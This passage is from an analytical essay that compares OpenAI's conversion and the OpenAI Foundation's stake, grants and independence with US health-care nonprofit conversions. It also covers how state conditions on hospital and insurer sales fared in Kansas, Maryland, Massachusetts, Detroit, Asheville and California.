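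High returns can also come from what the buyer does after the sale. David Cutler and Jill Horwitz studied the conversions of Wesley Medical Center and HealthOne, and found that finances improved partly because the for-profit companies were good at increasing payments from public programmes. A nonprofit seller may not have been able to earn that money itself. It could still have demanded a share, but most hospitals that converted had seen their finances deteriorate badly, and a seller that may have to close has little power to bargain for a higher price.

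### What OpenAI's charity gave up

OpenAI's nonprofit exchanged one claim on the company for another, so the reported $130 billion value of its stake is little help in judging whether the price was fair. Like HealthNet's foundation, it will gain if the shares turn out to be worth more than expected. It is difficult to decide whether 26 per cent was the right share.

Under the old structure, the nonprofit received all profits above the caps on investors' returns. The first investors' cap was 100 times their investment, but OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. The nonprofit also controlled the business and had a direct stake in it, which news reports in 2023 put at about 2 per cent.

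Nobody outside OpenAI could reliably value its nonprofit's claim. In late 2024, Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that valuation experts could not tell whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI said in a tax filing that it had no "controlled entities", which Rose Chan Loui took to mean that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits. At OpenAI's $157 billion valuation, that would have limited the claim to $78.5 billion, excluding the value of control.

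Control of OpenAI may have been the charity's most valuable asset. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI significantly more valuable to investors. Investors had also reserved the right to get $6.6 billion back, with 9 per cent interest, if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. Lawyers disagreed about whether the charity had to be paid for giving up control. Karen Blackistone, general counsel at an investment firm, saw no legal duty to pay for control separately, while Chan Loui and Horwitz thought the charity was owed compensation for everything of value it lost.

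In the end the nonprofit gave up only part of its control, since it still appoints the company's directors and can block decisions on safety. A full control premium would therefore be too much to ask, but some premium could still be due.

### Comparing the old claim with the new one

To simplify, let *C* be the most that all the capped investors together could receive, and let *V* be what the company turns out to be worth. Under the old structure, investors were paid first, so the nonprofit's claim was *V − C*, or nothing if *V* was less than *C*. Its new claim is 0.26*V*. The two are equal when *V − C* = 0.26*V*, which means *V* = *C*/0.74. The nonprofit is better off with its new stake only if the company is worth less than that.

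OpenAI has not disclosed the caps. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps totalled about $272 billion. Mowshowitz thinks that was too low when Levine made it, and OpenAI has raised more money since. The table therefore also shows a total of $1 trillion, chosen only for comparison.

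| Company value (billions of dollars) | Old claim if caps total 272 | Old claim if caps total 1,000 | New claim (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| 368 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 500 | 228 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,250 | 978 | 250 | 325 |
| 1,351 | 1,079 | 351 | 351 |
| 5,000 | 4,728 | 4,000 | 1,300 |

The nonprofit was already worse off with the lower caps at the $500 billion valuation implied by the October 2025 figures, but with the higher caps it is better off until OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. In both cases, it gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI became worth many trillions, in return for more money if OpenAI does only moderately well.

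The calculation leaves out the warrant, the old 2 per cent stake, any payment for control, and dilution (the fall in each owner's percentage when a company issues new shares). It also treats the company's eventual value as known, which tends to understate what the nonprofit gave up. A valuation of $500 billion might reflect equal chances that OpenAI will be worth nothing or $1 trillion. With caps of $272 billion, the old claim would then pay nothing half the time and $728 billion the other half, for an average of $364 billion, compared with $228 billion in the table.

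Mowshowitz puts the loss at more than $250 billion and thinks a case for over $500 billion is plausible. Under Levine's caps, and with no allowance for uncertainty, OpenAI would have to be worth about $705 billion for the loss to reach $250 billion. Mowshowitz's estimate is therefore reasonable for someone who expected OpenAI to keep growing quickly, but it depends on caps that nobody outside the company can check.

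There is a reasonable case for the swap. The old claim would have paid nothing until investors had received everything they were due, which might have taken decades, and a charity may sensibly prefer a solid stake to an unlikely payout. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay adds that the restructuring should help OpenAI grow faster, so a smaller share might be worth as much. With the lower caps, if OpenAI would have been worth $500 billion under the old structure, it would have to be worth about $877 billion under the new one for the nonprofit to break even, which seems possible. If it would have been worth $1.25 trillion under the old structure, it would have to reach about $3.8 trillion.

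Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the caps on money it had already received. Some earlier investors could demand refunds, but he doubts that people who had invested at a valuation below $200 billion would want their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. His objection is strong because a need for new capital does not explain a gift to existing investors.

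### The warrant, OpenAI's reply and the states' advisers

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. That would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares did not change. The warrant is meant to return some of the gains the nonprofit gave up in the best outcomes. OpenAI has called the additional equity "significant" but has not said how many shares it means. The Information reported that at a valuation of $5 trillion the nonprofit could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars. In the table, the gap at that value is between $2.7 trillion and $3.4 trillion.

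Not for Private Gain worries that the warrant rewards speed. The coalition reads the condition as a tenfold rise in share price within 15 years, which could tempt the nonprofit's directors to approve a risky release. OpenAI's wording is a tenfold increase "after 15 years". If OpenAI measures the price only at the end of that period, the directors have less reason to hurry, though they would still profit from growth.

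OpenAI answers its critics by saying that the nonprofit is now rich and will get richer as the company succeeds. Taylor described it as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever. In May 2025 the company told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would exchange its economic interests for "a substantial equity stake", according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. The reply is accurate, but a charity can be very rich and still have been underpaid. To answer the critics, OpenAI would have to compare the nonprofit's new stake with its old claim, which requires knowing the caps.

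The attorneys general were better equipped than the regulators who dealt with HMOs in the 1980s. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the state's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser, and her review covered whether the nonprofit was treated fairly financially. The outcome for the nonprofit also improved during the negotiations. In January 2025, news reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not for Private Gain calculates was between 9 and 19 per cent of the company. Still, Delaware's announcement doesn't estimate what the nonprofit's old claim was worth, so outsiders can't check the conclusion for themselves.

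### What the stake is worth now

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are presumably the warrant. If so, someone has now valued it, although its terms are still secret.

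The stake has almost certainly gained value since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, and in November it raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. The Foundation's current percentage is less certain. An unconfirmed online document, *Leaked Cap Table* (2026), puts it at 25.8 per cent in April 2026, with the company worth $852 billion. That percentage looks too high, because if the $122 billion all went into new shares, existing owners' percentages should have fallen by about a seventh, which would leave the Foundation with around 22 per cent.

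At the November valuation, a stake of 22 to 26 per cent would be worth $275 billion to $325 billion, not counting the warrant. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that most of this wealth exists only on paper. To spend it, the Foundation has to sell shares or borrow against them, and selling quickly could push the price down because its stake is so large.

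## What the successor foundations did with the money

A charity that gets a full price for its business still has to use the money for something like its old work. How far it can do that depends on whether anyone else supplies that work. A foundation that used to run a hospital can pay local clinics to treat people without insurance, but one that used to run an insurer cannot buy back the power to set that insurer's premiums.

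### The foundations and their purposes

*Update from the Field* (2021), by the health funders' association Grantmakers In Health, counts 303 conversion foundations in the United States, with almost $40 billion in assets in 2018. Some came from sales to other nonprofits rather than from conversions to for-profit status. The count also depends on how thorough the search is. *Health legacy foundations* (2014), a census by Niggel and Brandon, found 306, while Grantmakers In Health knew of only 242 in late 2015.

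Most of these foundations are small. Half hold less than about $54 million, and nine hold more than $1 billion. Hospitals and health systems produced 83 per cent of them, but the largest, the California Endowment, came from an insurer.

The law generally requires the new foundation's purpose to be similar to the original nonprofit's, but "similar" can be interpreted broadly. *Update from the Field* (Treanor and Dann, 2017) surveyed 104 of the foundations and found that 78 per cent worked in a local or regional area, often the one the old hospital had served. They commonly paid for access to care, disease prevention and mental health, and over the previous decade they had expanded into housing, transport, education and economic development.

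### How the grants compare with a hospital's charity

*The Role of Healthcare Conversion Foundations in Investing in Population Health* (Balio, Galler and Meit, 2024) uses tax filings from 2011 to 2021 to study 51 foundations that came from hospitals or health systems. The foundations gave away $382 million in 2021. Over the whole period, they gave an average of $20.21 a year for each resident of the counties they served. The median was only $7.42, because a few foundations that were very rich for their area raised the average.

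Earlier researchers cited by Balio and colleagues estimated that nonprofit hospitals spent a median of $130 per resident on community benefits. About $11 of that, by one estimate, went to broad efforts to improve health, and much of the rest was free care. A foundation may therefore match hospitals in preventing illness while spending far less on people who cannot pay for treatment. The comparison is rough because the hospital figures cover many hospitals, while each foundation figure covers only one foundation.

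A converted hospital still gives free care, but less of it. Thorpe and colleagues measured a drop of about $400,000 per hospital in the 1990s. The foundations in Balio and colleagues' sample gave away an average of 4.1 per cent of their assets each year. At that rate, a foundation with $54 million would give about $2.2 million, well above the lost free care even after allowing for inflation. This favours the sale view, at least in money terms.

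The foundations' grants may not benefit the people the nonprofits had served. Someone who loses free treatment at a clinic gains little from a grant for a new park. Inside Philanthropy's *These Health Foundations Are Everywhere. And They're Stepping Up Their Game* reports more encouraging research by the consultancy Bridgespan, which found that the foundations gave over $1.3 billion a year, largely to help people on low incomes get care. That figure doesn't show whether anyone became healthier. Balio and colleagues also measured spending, not results, and they call for research comparing foundations' grants with what the hospitals had previously done for their communities.

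### The two California foundations

Blue Cross of California's conversion in 1996 created two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The HealthCare Foundation was to sell the WellPoint shares gradually and pass 80 per cent of the proceeds to the Endowment. Each foundation had its own board, separate from the company's.

The money has lasted. The Endowment had $3.5 billion in 1999, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Health-Conversion Funds Hold $16-Billion in Assets*, and $3.8 billion in 2018. Prices rose by about half over that period, so its purchasing power fell by more than a quarter. But since its founding it has also given away nearly as much as it now holds.

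The Endowment's grants moved steadily away from the work of an insurer. Robert Ross, then its chief executive, said in a 2013 interview that it had shifted from mostly funding direct services to funding advocacy and policy change, and by his own assessment it had won significant victories. The strategy makes sense. If the Endowment gives away 4 per cent of its assets a year, it has about $4 to spend on each Californian, which would pay for little insurance for people whom insurers reject. Lieber's findings on community rating suggest that a change in the law could do much more for them. Funding advocacy may therefore be the closest a foundation can get to Blue Cross's old mission, although nothing obliged the Endowment to choose it.

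### Foundations tied to the converted company

A foundation that shares directors with the converted company may choose grants that suit the company. A foundation that keeps its wealth in the company's shares has a similar problem, even if its directors are independent. For example, an insurer's foundation that owns $1 billion of the insurer's shares would lose $200 million if it funded a successful campaign to cap premiums and the shares fell by 20 per cent as a result.

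In Treanor and Dann's survey, 87 per cent of health foundations had no continuing financial relationship with the organisation that had converted. Of the rest, some still owned part of that organisation, some held shares in the company that had bought it, and some paid for hospital programmes. Balio and colleagues cite a Grantmakers In Health estimate that about a third of foundations are still engaged with the organisation they came from, but that figure may include non-financial ties.

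Holding shares for a while can pay off, as it did for HealthNet's foundation, so the usual approach is to take shares as payment and sell them over several years. California's two foundations did this.

### Empire Blue Cross and the state of New York

Government can also take the money. When Empire Blue Cross and Blue Shield converted in New York in 2002, the legislature directed 95 per cent of the proceeds to the state and left 5 per cent for a new charity, the New York State Health Foundation. According to *The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross*, the state used the money to subsidise health-care institutions and repay political obligations. Part of it funded raises for health-care workers.

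Consumers Union and others sued, and New York's highest court ruled for the state in 2005. Horwitz and Fremont-Smith (2005) argued that the legislature had no power to redirect charitable funds, because courts had rejected such attempts by legislatures for centuries. They also criticised the attorney general for defending the state instead of the public's interest in the assets. An attorney general both represents the state and supervises its charities, so when the state takes charitable money, the official who would normally object is also the state's lawyer.

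Patients may have gained as much from the state's spending as they would have from a foundation's grants. But if the state would have paid for some of it anyway, that part of the charity's money replaced taxes. The state could also spend the money only once, whereas the California Endowment was still making grants 25 years after Blue Cross converted.

Nothing like this has happened to the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware and California left its assets with the nonprofit, and neither state took a share.

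### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and paid

The OpenAI Foundation pledged an initial $25 billion for two areas, curing diseases and "technical solutions to AI resilience", which means reducing the risks of AI. In January 2026 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI had declined to say when it would spend the money. The foundation has since added a third programme, for civil society and philanthropy.

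OpenAI's nonprofit made grants of $7.5 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, called the first round after the restructuring "an embarrassingly small amount of money". But by early December 2026, the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Eastmoney news report *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026).

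A billion dollars is 4 per cent of the pledge and 0.6 per cent of the $167 billion that the Foundation held at the end of 2025. At that pace, the Foundation would approve spending worth about 0.9 per cent of its assets in a full year. American law requires private foundations to distribute about 5 per cent a year, which here would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because, despite its name, it is legally a public charity. Critics object to the exemption, but about half of the health foundations have it too.

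A slow start is also understandable. According to Slashdot, the nonprofit entered 2025 with only about $14 million on hand. It hired more staff during 2026 and was still recruiting in August. A new organisation that tried to give away $8 billion in its first year would probably waste much of it. The slow pace will be harder to excuse if the Foundation is still giving away less than 1 per cent in a few years.

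### Its independence and its shares

The OpenAI Foundation is not independent by the standard California set in the 1990s. In January 2026 it shared all but one of its directors with the company, so largely the same people ran the business and decided what the charity should fund. Catherine Bracy, who founded the nonprofit TechEquity, called it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, has pressed for more separation, as did a commission that OpenAI appointed in 2025, whose members included Ross, former head of the California Endowment. The commission, whose advice was not binding, disbanded after reporting.

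Some critics also had reason to feel intimidated. In its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications about their organising and funding. Ross called this "distressing". But PICO California, a member of the coalition, received $450,000 from the Foundation with no unusual limits on its advocacy and said it would keep pressing for change. That grant does not look like an attempt to buy silence, though a single grant is weak evidence.

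Nearly all the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. Even at the low estimate of its stake's value in November 2026, $275 billion, a 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the Foundation more than its entire $25 billion pledge. Holding so much in one company has paid off so far. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before new investment in February 2026 (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). But in the autumn some investors cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI, and OpenAI's target for a funding round fell by $10 billion, to about $20 billion (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026).

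Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would also help if one of OpenAI's systems caused a disaster, because the shares would probably fall just when the Foundation most needed money to deal with the consequences.

OpenAI considers it an advantage that the charity gets richer as the company does. A spokesperson for the OpenAI Foundation said it would use its shares to support its mission. Neither point rules out selling some of the shares. Unlike the health foundations, though, the OpenAI Foundation is also supposed to control the company, which gives it a reason to remain a large shareholder.

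### Good grants and the founding purpose

Some of the grants look very good on their merits. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers everywhere can use. One project will collect data on how small molecules are absorbed and spread through the body, so that developers can drop bad drug candidates sooner. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that no single institution has enough incentive to pay for data that benefits everyone, which is a standard and convincing case for charity. It is too early to know the results.

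Whether such grants serve the charity's stated purpose, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, depends on how broadly that purpose is read. On a broad reading, better medicines that researchers discover with AI are the kind of benefit the charity should spread, but almost any useful grant involving AI would also qualify. On a narrower reading, the purpose concerns how developers build and release AGI, which a treatment for Alzheimer's disease would not change. Not for Private Gain objected to the original plan on the grounds that other good works cannot replace the stated purpose. The same objection applies to these grants if they become the Foundation's main activity.

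The AI resilience programme is easier to defend on the narrow reading. The Foundation also added Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, to its board in September 2026. But grants can only pay for research and advice that a developer is free to ignore. The Foundation has to rely on its control of OpenAI to influence the company's own decisions.

Other grants could help the charity's beneficiaries while also enlarging the market in which OpenAI sells. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits exploring uses of AI. The nonprofits may choose any company's tools, or none, so the grants are not simply marketing for ChatGPT. The foundation also has a $50 million partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation to help cities use advanced AI in public services.

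Grants that might cost OpenAI money would be better evidence of the Foundation's independence. The Foundation could pay outsiders to test OpenAI's models and publish what they find, or support campaigns for laws that OpenAI opposes. In late 2025 OpenAI offered $2 million for research on the harms of AI. Some observers welcomed the offer, but others called it "grantwashing" and warned that small grants could give researchers a conflict of interest while leaving the largest risks unaddressed.

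## Which legal safeguards held in health care

Grants can do little about how a new owner runs a hospital or an insurer. State officials who wanted to influence that could block a conversion or approve it in return for promises. Insurers whose conversions failed in the early 2000s are still not owned by shareholders. Promises proved less reliable, and Mission Health in North Carolina shows in unusual detail how a promise can fail even when officials are watching.

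### Refusal in Kansas

In 2001 Anthem agreed to buy Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas for $190 million. The Kansas insurer had given up its nonprofit status in 1992 and become a mutual, so the state reviewed the sale under insurance law, not charity law. The policyholders approved the deal. The insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, found that they would receive a fair payment and that no executive would profit, but she still rejected the sale in February 2002. The Kansas Supreme Court's *Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Kansas, Inc. v. Praeger* sets out her reasons.

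Sebelius expected premiums to rise. For six years the insurer had lost 2 to 3 per cent on its policies, which its large surplus covered, and it planned to break even by 2005. Anthem wanted to match its most profitable competitors, which earned 4.5 to 5 per cent. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, working for the state's review team, assumed that Anthem would aim for only 2.5 per cent. Even then, Anthem would have to raise premiums 14 per cent faster than medical costs required, and about 7 per cent more than the insurer itself planned. Individuals and small businesses would pay most of the increase, because large employers could shop around.

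She also expected the insurer to weaken, because it would pay out $131 million of its $286 million surplus before the sale. Anthem would then reduce the remaining surplus to between $90 million and $112.5 million.

A district judge overturned the refusal. He reasoned that the remaining surplus would still exceed the legal minimum and that any premium increase would need the commissioner's approval. The second point is close to the regulation view, since it substitutes control of prices for control of ownership. The state's Supreme Court disagreed in August 2003. It held that meeting the legal minimum does not show that an acquisition serves the public, and that Sebelius had enough evidence for her forecasts. Anthem then gave up the acquisition, according to KFF Health News' *Kansas Supreme Court Upholds Ruling Blocking Sale of BlueCross BlueShield of Kansas*. The insurer is still a mutual.

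The Kansas insurer had 67 per cent of its market, so Dafny's later findings on large Blue Cross insurers support Sebelius's forecast. The case also poses a problem for the sale view, because the sale could have harmed the public even though the price was fair.

### Refusal in Maryland and withdrawal in North Carolina

Maryland's commissioner, Steven Larsen, refused in March 2003 to let CareFirst become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.37 billion. Independent appraisers valued the company at $1.7 billion to $1.8 billion, according to the Maryland General Assembly, so the public would have lost about a fifth to a quarter of that value. Larsen said the board had "completely failed to recognize the mission of CareFirst as a nonprofit company", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Maryland Rejects CareFirst-WellPoint Deal* (2003).

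Larsen's report, published by the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), explains why the price was so low. WellPoint was bidding against Trigon, a for-profit insurer based in Virginia. CareFirst ran the auction so that the two would offer about the same price, which left it free to choose between them on other grounds. Trigon would probably have paid more, but nobody asked it to. CareFirst relied on regulators to make sure the price was fair.

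The other grounds included bonuses for CareFirst's executives. Both bidders objected, but only WellPoint agreed to pay the bonuses, in a modified form. WellPoint's chief executive testified that he had understood them to be a condition of the sale. Larsen called them "nothing more than a ransom". Maryland law barred officers from profiting from a conversion in this way, and CareFirst knew the law well because it had helped develop it in 1998. The only written legal advice to the board on its duties in the sale did not mention that rule.

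CareFirst argued that it needed to convert to get capital. The investment firm Blackstone examined the figures and found that CareFirst could meet its spending needs and that the company's consultants had underestimated its available cash. A regulator who accepted CareFirst's own account of its finances would have missed this.

WellPoint did not appeal. Maryland's legislature then moved to replace the CareFirst directors who had approved the sale. According to the D.C. Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (2003), a new law created a committee, chosen by the governor and legislative leaders, to nominate new Maryland directors, and it limited directors' pay. Beaulieu had suggested similar measures for insurers that neglect their mission. CareFirst remains a nonprofit.

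Blue Cross and Blue Shield of North Carolina withdrew its application to become a for-profit in July 2003, after it failed to agree on terms with state officials and before the insurance commissioner had ruled. It is still a nonprofit, but in 2023 the legislature allowed it to reorganise under a nonprofit holding company, over the insurance commissioner's objections. A refusal to allow a conversion does not expire, but a legislature can still change the law behind it.

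In Kansas and Maryland, the companies needed officials' approval to close their deals, which gave the officials far more power than a right to be notified would have. But blocking a conversion preserves an organisation's nonprofit form but not necessarily its conduct, as Blue Shield of California shows.

### Steward kept its promises until they ran out

Caritas Christi, a Catholic chain of six hospitals in Massachusetts, was short of money and had an underfunded pension plan. In 2010 the private-equity firm Cerberus bought it and created a company called Steward to run it. Cerberus promised to spend $400 million on the hospitals and to keep them open for at least three years. The attorney general's office monitored Steward for five years and found in its final report, in 2015, that the company had largely done what it promised.

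In 2016 Steward sold the hospitals' land and buildings to Medical Properties Trust, a property company, for about $1.25 billion and began paying rent on them. It used part of the money to pay its investors and later expanded into other states. In May 2024 it filed for bankruptcy. Of the original six hospitals, Carney Hospital in Boston closed that August, Norwood Hospital never reopened after flooding in 2020, and nonprofits took over the other four.

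Steward met most of the conditions, so it is hard to say that they failed. They dealt with the risks people saw in 2010, such as a quick sale or too little investment, and they lasted about as long as a private-equity firm usually keeps a company. A longer promise might not have saved the hospitals, since an owner without money can't keep them open. A permanent rule against selling the buildings, or a limit on debt and payments to investors, would have been more useful. Without the conversion, some of the hospitals might have closed years earlier, so it may still have helped patients for a while.

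### Detroit's promise to spend money

In 2010, Michigan's attorney general approved the sale of Detroit Medical Center, a nonprofit with eight hospitals and many poor patients, to the chain Vanguard. Vanguard promised to spend $850 million on buildings and equipment within five years, and to keep the hospitals open and maintain their charity-care policy for ten years. A small nonprofit called Legacy DMC remained after the sale to monitor the company and could enforce the agreement. Tenet, another chain, took on the promises when it bought Vanguard in 2013.

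Vanguard's promise to spend money on the hospitals was unusually strong. Anyone with access to the accounts could check it, and Vanguard backed $500 million of it with a promissory note payable to Legacy DMC, the organisation monitoring it. The note's balance fell as Vanguard spent the money or set it aside, so if Vanguard had stopped building, it would have owed Legacy DMC the rest. The money paid for a new heart hospital and a new children's tower, among other things.

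The promises did not help with quality that was harder to measure. In 2016 inspectors found problems with how surgical instruments were cleaned, which surgeons had complained about since before the sale. Vanguard did not cause the problem, but a promise to spend money on buildings gave nobody a way to make Vanguard or Tenet fix it. The ten-year promises expired at the end of 2020, and Tenet has since been free to make its own decisions about the hospitals.

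### How Mission Health's promises became so vague

In 2019 HCA, the chain that had bought Wesley Medical Center in 1985, paid $1.5 billion for the nonprofit Mission Health in western North Carolina. It promised that for ten years it would not sell or close Mission's main hospital, in Asheville, and would "not discontinue the provision of" a list of services there, including emergency, trauma and cancer care. Dogwood Health Trust, the conversion foundation, oversees the agreement with help from an independent monitor. If Dogwood fails to enforce the promises on services within 40 days of a warning, the attorney general can do so on its behalf.

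Josh Stein, then the attorney general, had 30 days to review the sale and could extend the review by another 30. He found the price fair, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023). He also got HCA to move the end date of some promises from 2024 to 2029 and to let him enforce the agreement himself, as the department's *Timeline of Attorney General Josh Stein’s Oversight of HCA Healthcare* (2023) records. He did not change the clause that has caused most of the trouble, which covers services at the main hospital.

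The evidence in the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) shows how that clause came about. Ronald Paulus, Mission's chief executive, told HCA that his board's two concerns were the size of the foundation and keeping the hospital's services for at least ten years. He wanted the contract to define those services as whatever Mission offered at signing. HCA resisted, and Paulus understood why, since nobody could list everything a hospital does. He eventually accepted a literal list and wrote that he was trusting HCA to continue the many obvious things not on it.

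Before Stein approved the sale, one of his lawyers told her colleagues that Mission's board thought HCA had agreed to maintain services at their current levels, but that the contract contained no such promise and HCA said it would never have agreed to one. So the seller, the buyer and at least some of the state's lawyers had reason to know that the clause might not mean what the public thought it meant. Hart and colleagues described this weakness of contracts, and the parties here also wanted to close the deal.

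### What happened when North Carolina sued

Stein sued in December 2023, alleging that HCA had let emergency and cancer care deteriorate so badly that it had broken its promise. According to figures from the lawsuit, reported in WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024), patients in Mission's emergency department waited an average of 236 minutes, compared with 161 nationally. HCA replied that the contract was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required", according to Jones's *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*.

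In July 2026 Judge Julianna Earp decided which parts of the case should go to trial. Her ruling shows how much depended on the wording:

- **"Shall not discontinue".** The state says HCA must maintain services at the levels it inherited. HCA says it only has to avoid eliminating a service completely. Earp found both readings reasonable, so a trial must settle what the parties meant.
- **"Provision".** HCA argued that it only had to supply rooms, staff and equipment for any doctors who chose to use them. Earp rejected this. HCA must actually make the services available to patients.
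- **Cancer care.** Oncologists employed by the hospital saw 128 new patients in December 2022 and 10 in December 2023. HCA says it never eliminated the service and that the state has not identified anyone it turned away for a first course of chemotherapy. Earp left this for trial. She did the same with complex care for blood cancers, because the negotiators had removed the word "hematology" from a draft of the list.
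- **Trauma care.** The contract requires emergency and trauma services "generally consistent" with the hospital's Level II trauma programme, a status with published national standards. One standard allows at most two patients per nurse in intensive care. Two employees said that three was common. HCA's witness said the hospital exceeded the limit less than four times a month. Earp thought that even this might be too often and sent the claim to trial.
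- **Ear, nose and throat surgery.** The state claimed that HCA had failed to offer this consistently, but it identified no evidence, so HCA won.

The trauma clause was easier for the court to assess than the cancer clause, because the judge could compare staffing with a number set by someone outside the dispute. The word "generally" removed much of that advantage. Even a strict standard would have needed frequent checks, since North Carolina renews a hospital's trauma status only every four years.

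The independent monitor's findings were mixed. When Stein sued, HCA pointed out that the monitor had confirmed its compliance in the most recent review, according to WUNC (2023). The state, however, relied on a federal inspection that found incidents in 2022 and 2023 had put patients in "immediate jeopardy". A monitor who checks whether a service still exists can truthfully report compliance while patients are in danger. Mountain Xpress reported that Dogwood later used a monitor's findings to warn HCA of three possible breaches, covering emergency and cancer services, HCA's standing with Medicare and Medicaid, and charity care. Carolina Public Press' *HCA potentially not in compliance with purchase deal for NC hospital group* reports possible breaches for a second consecutive year.

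HCA has little to lose if a court finds it in breach. Dogwood's lawyer told Carolina Public Press that the only remedy under the agreement is specific performance, which means making HCA do what it promised. Suppose a company saves $10 million a year by breaking such a promise, and a court orders it to comply after five years. It has to start spending the money again, but it keeps the $50 million, less its legal fees. This gives the company a financial reason to break the promise and prolong the lawsuit.

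Federal inspectors have a stronger remedy, because a hospital that fails to correct an immediate-jeopardy finding can lose its Medicare payments. That threat gets problems fixed quickly, and it applies to every hospital that takes Medicare, whoever owns it. But *The murky future of Mission* (Livingston, 2026) reports four such findings at Mission in five years, so the fixes don't seem to have lasted. This evidence supports the view that federal rules had more effect than the contract, but it doesn't show that they were enough.

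The case had no trial date after the July ruling. In October 2026 HCA was disputing the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all, according to North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026), although it had accepted at the time of the sale that the attorney general could enforce it. The ten-year promises end in January 2029. After that HCA must still continue the services unless it runs short of qualified doctors or other clinical staff. Some promises were much shorter. HCA could give up long-term acute care after two years, so it broke no promise when it closed the specialty hospital that provided such care, according to Asheville Watchdog's *Mission Tries to Retain Beds It Gave up*.

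### Whether conditions survive bankruptcy

American bankruptcy law lets a court sell a failed company's property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it. This helps creditors, because a buyer will pay more for a hospital that comes without old obligations. It also means a condition may stop protecting patients just when a hospital is most likely to close.

In 2015 a hedge fund, BlueMountain, took over the management of six California hospitals that had belonged to a Catholic charity, the Daughters of Charity, and obtained an option to buy them. Kamala Harris, then the state's attorney general, allowed this on conditions that included keeping services going, many of them for ten years. The hospital group, renamed Verity Health, was still legally a nonprofit when it filed for bankruptcy in 2018.

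Verity then sold two of its hospitals to Santa Clara County. The attorney general argued that the 2015 conditions still applied, but the bankruptcy judge, Ernest Robles, treated them as an interest in the property that the sale could remove. Patients may not have lost much, since the buyer was a public body that wanted to run the hospitals. The precedent could matter more if a buyer wanted to cut services.

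That question arose in 2019, when a for-profit company agreed to buy the remaining four hospitals for $610 million and the state attached new conditions. Robles ruled that the company could buy the hospitals without the conditions it had not accepted. The company still failed to complete the purchase, and one of the hospitals, St. Vincent in Los Angeles, closed in January 2020. Later that year Verity sold St. Francis Medical Center and Seton Medical Center to other companies, both under conditions set by the state.

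The old conditions did not survive, but the state could sometimes get new ones from the next buyer. It had some legal support, because since 2005 federal bankruptcy law has required a nonprofit that sells its property to follow the state rules that would apply outside bankruptcy. Lawyers disagree about how far this protects conditions from an earlier deal, and one judge's rulings do not bind courts elsewhere. The rule also protects only property that a nonprofit still owns, so a state can rely on it much less once a for-profit company such as Steward owns the hospital.

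A condition is safer if it does not depend on the owner staying solvent. A mortgage or other security over the property gives the public's representative a claim that a bankruptcy court must address, usually by paying it from the proceeds. Money set aside in advance is safer still. Vanguard's note to Legacy DMC, by contrast, was unsecured and ranked behind other debts, so it would have been worth little if Vanguard had failed.

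### Who may sue

In most states, only the attorney general and, usually, a charity's own directors can sue to make its directors do their duty to the public. The law limits who can sue because a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous to identify, and because charities would have to spend their money on lawyers if anyone could sue them. California's statute also allows suits by officers, members, people with a contract or property interest in the charity's assets, and anyone the attorney general authorizes to sue on the state's behalf.

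Courts sometimes make an exception for people with a special interest. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the trustees of a free home for poor, elderly widows in Washington, D.C., wanted to close it, sell the property and spend the money on other help for older people. The court let women who were eligible to live there sue, because they belonged to a small and clearly defined group. The exception would be much harder to apply to everyone who might need a particular hospital, let alone to all of humanity.

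After a conversion, the new owner's duties come mostly from its contract, so people who are not named in the contract have even less to rely on. Around Asheville, others tried and mostly failed:

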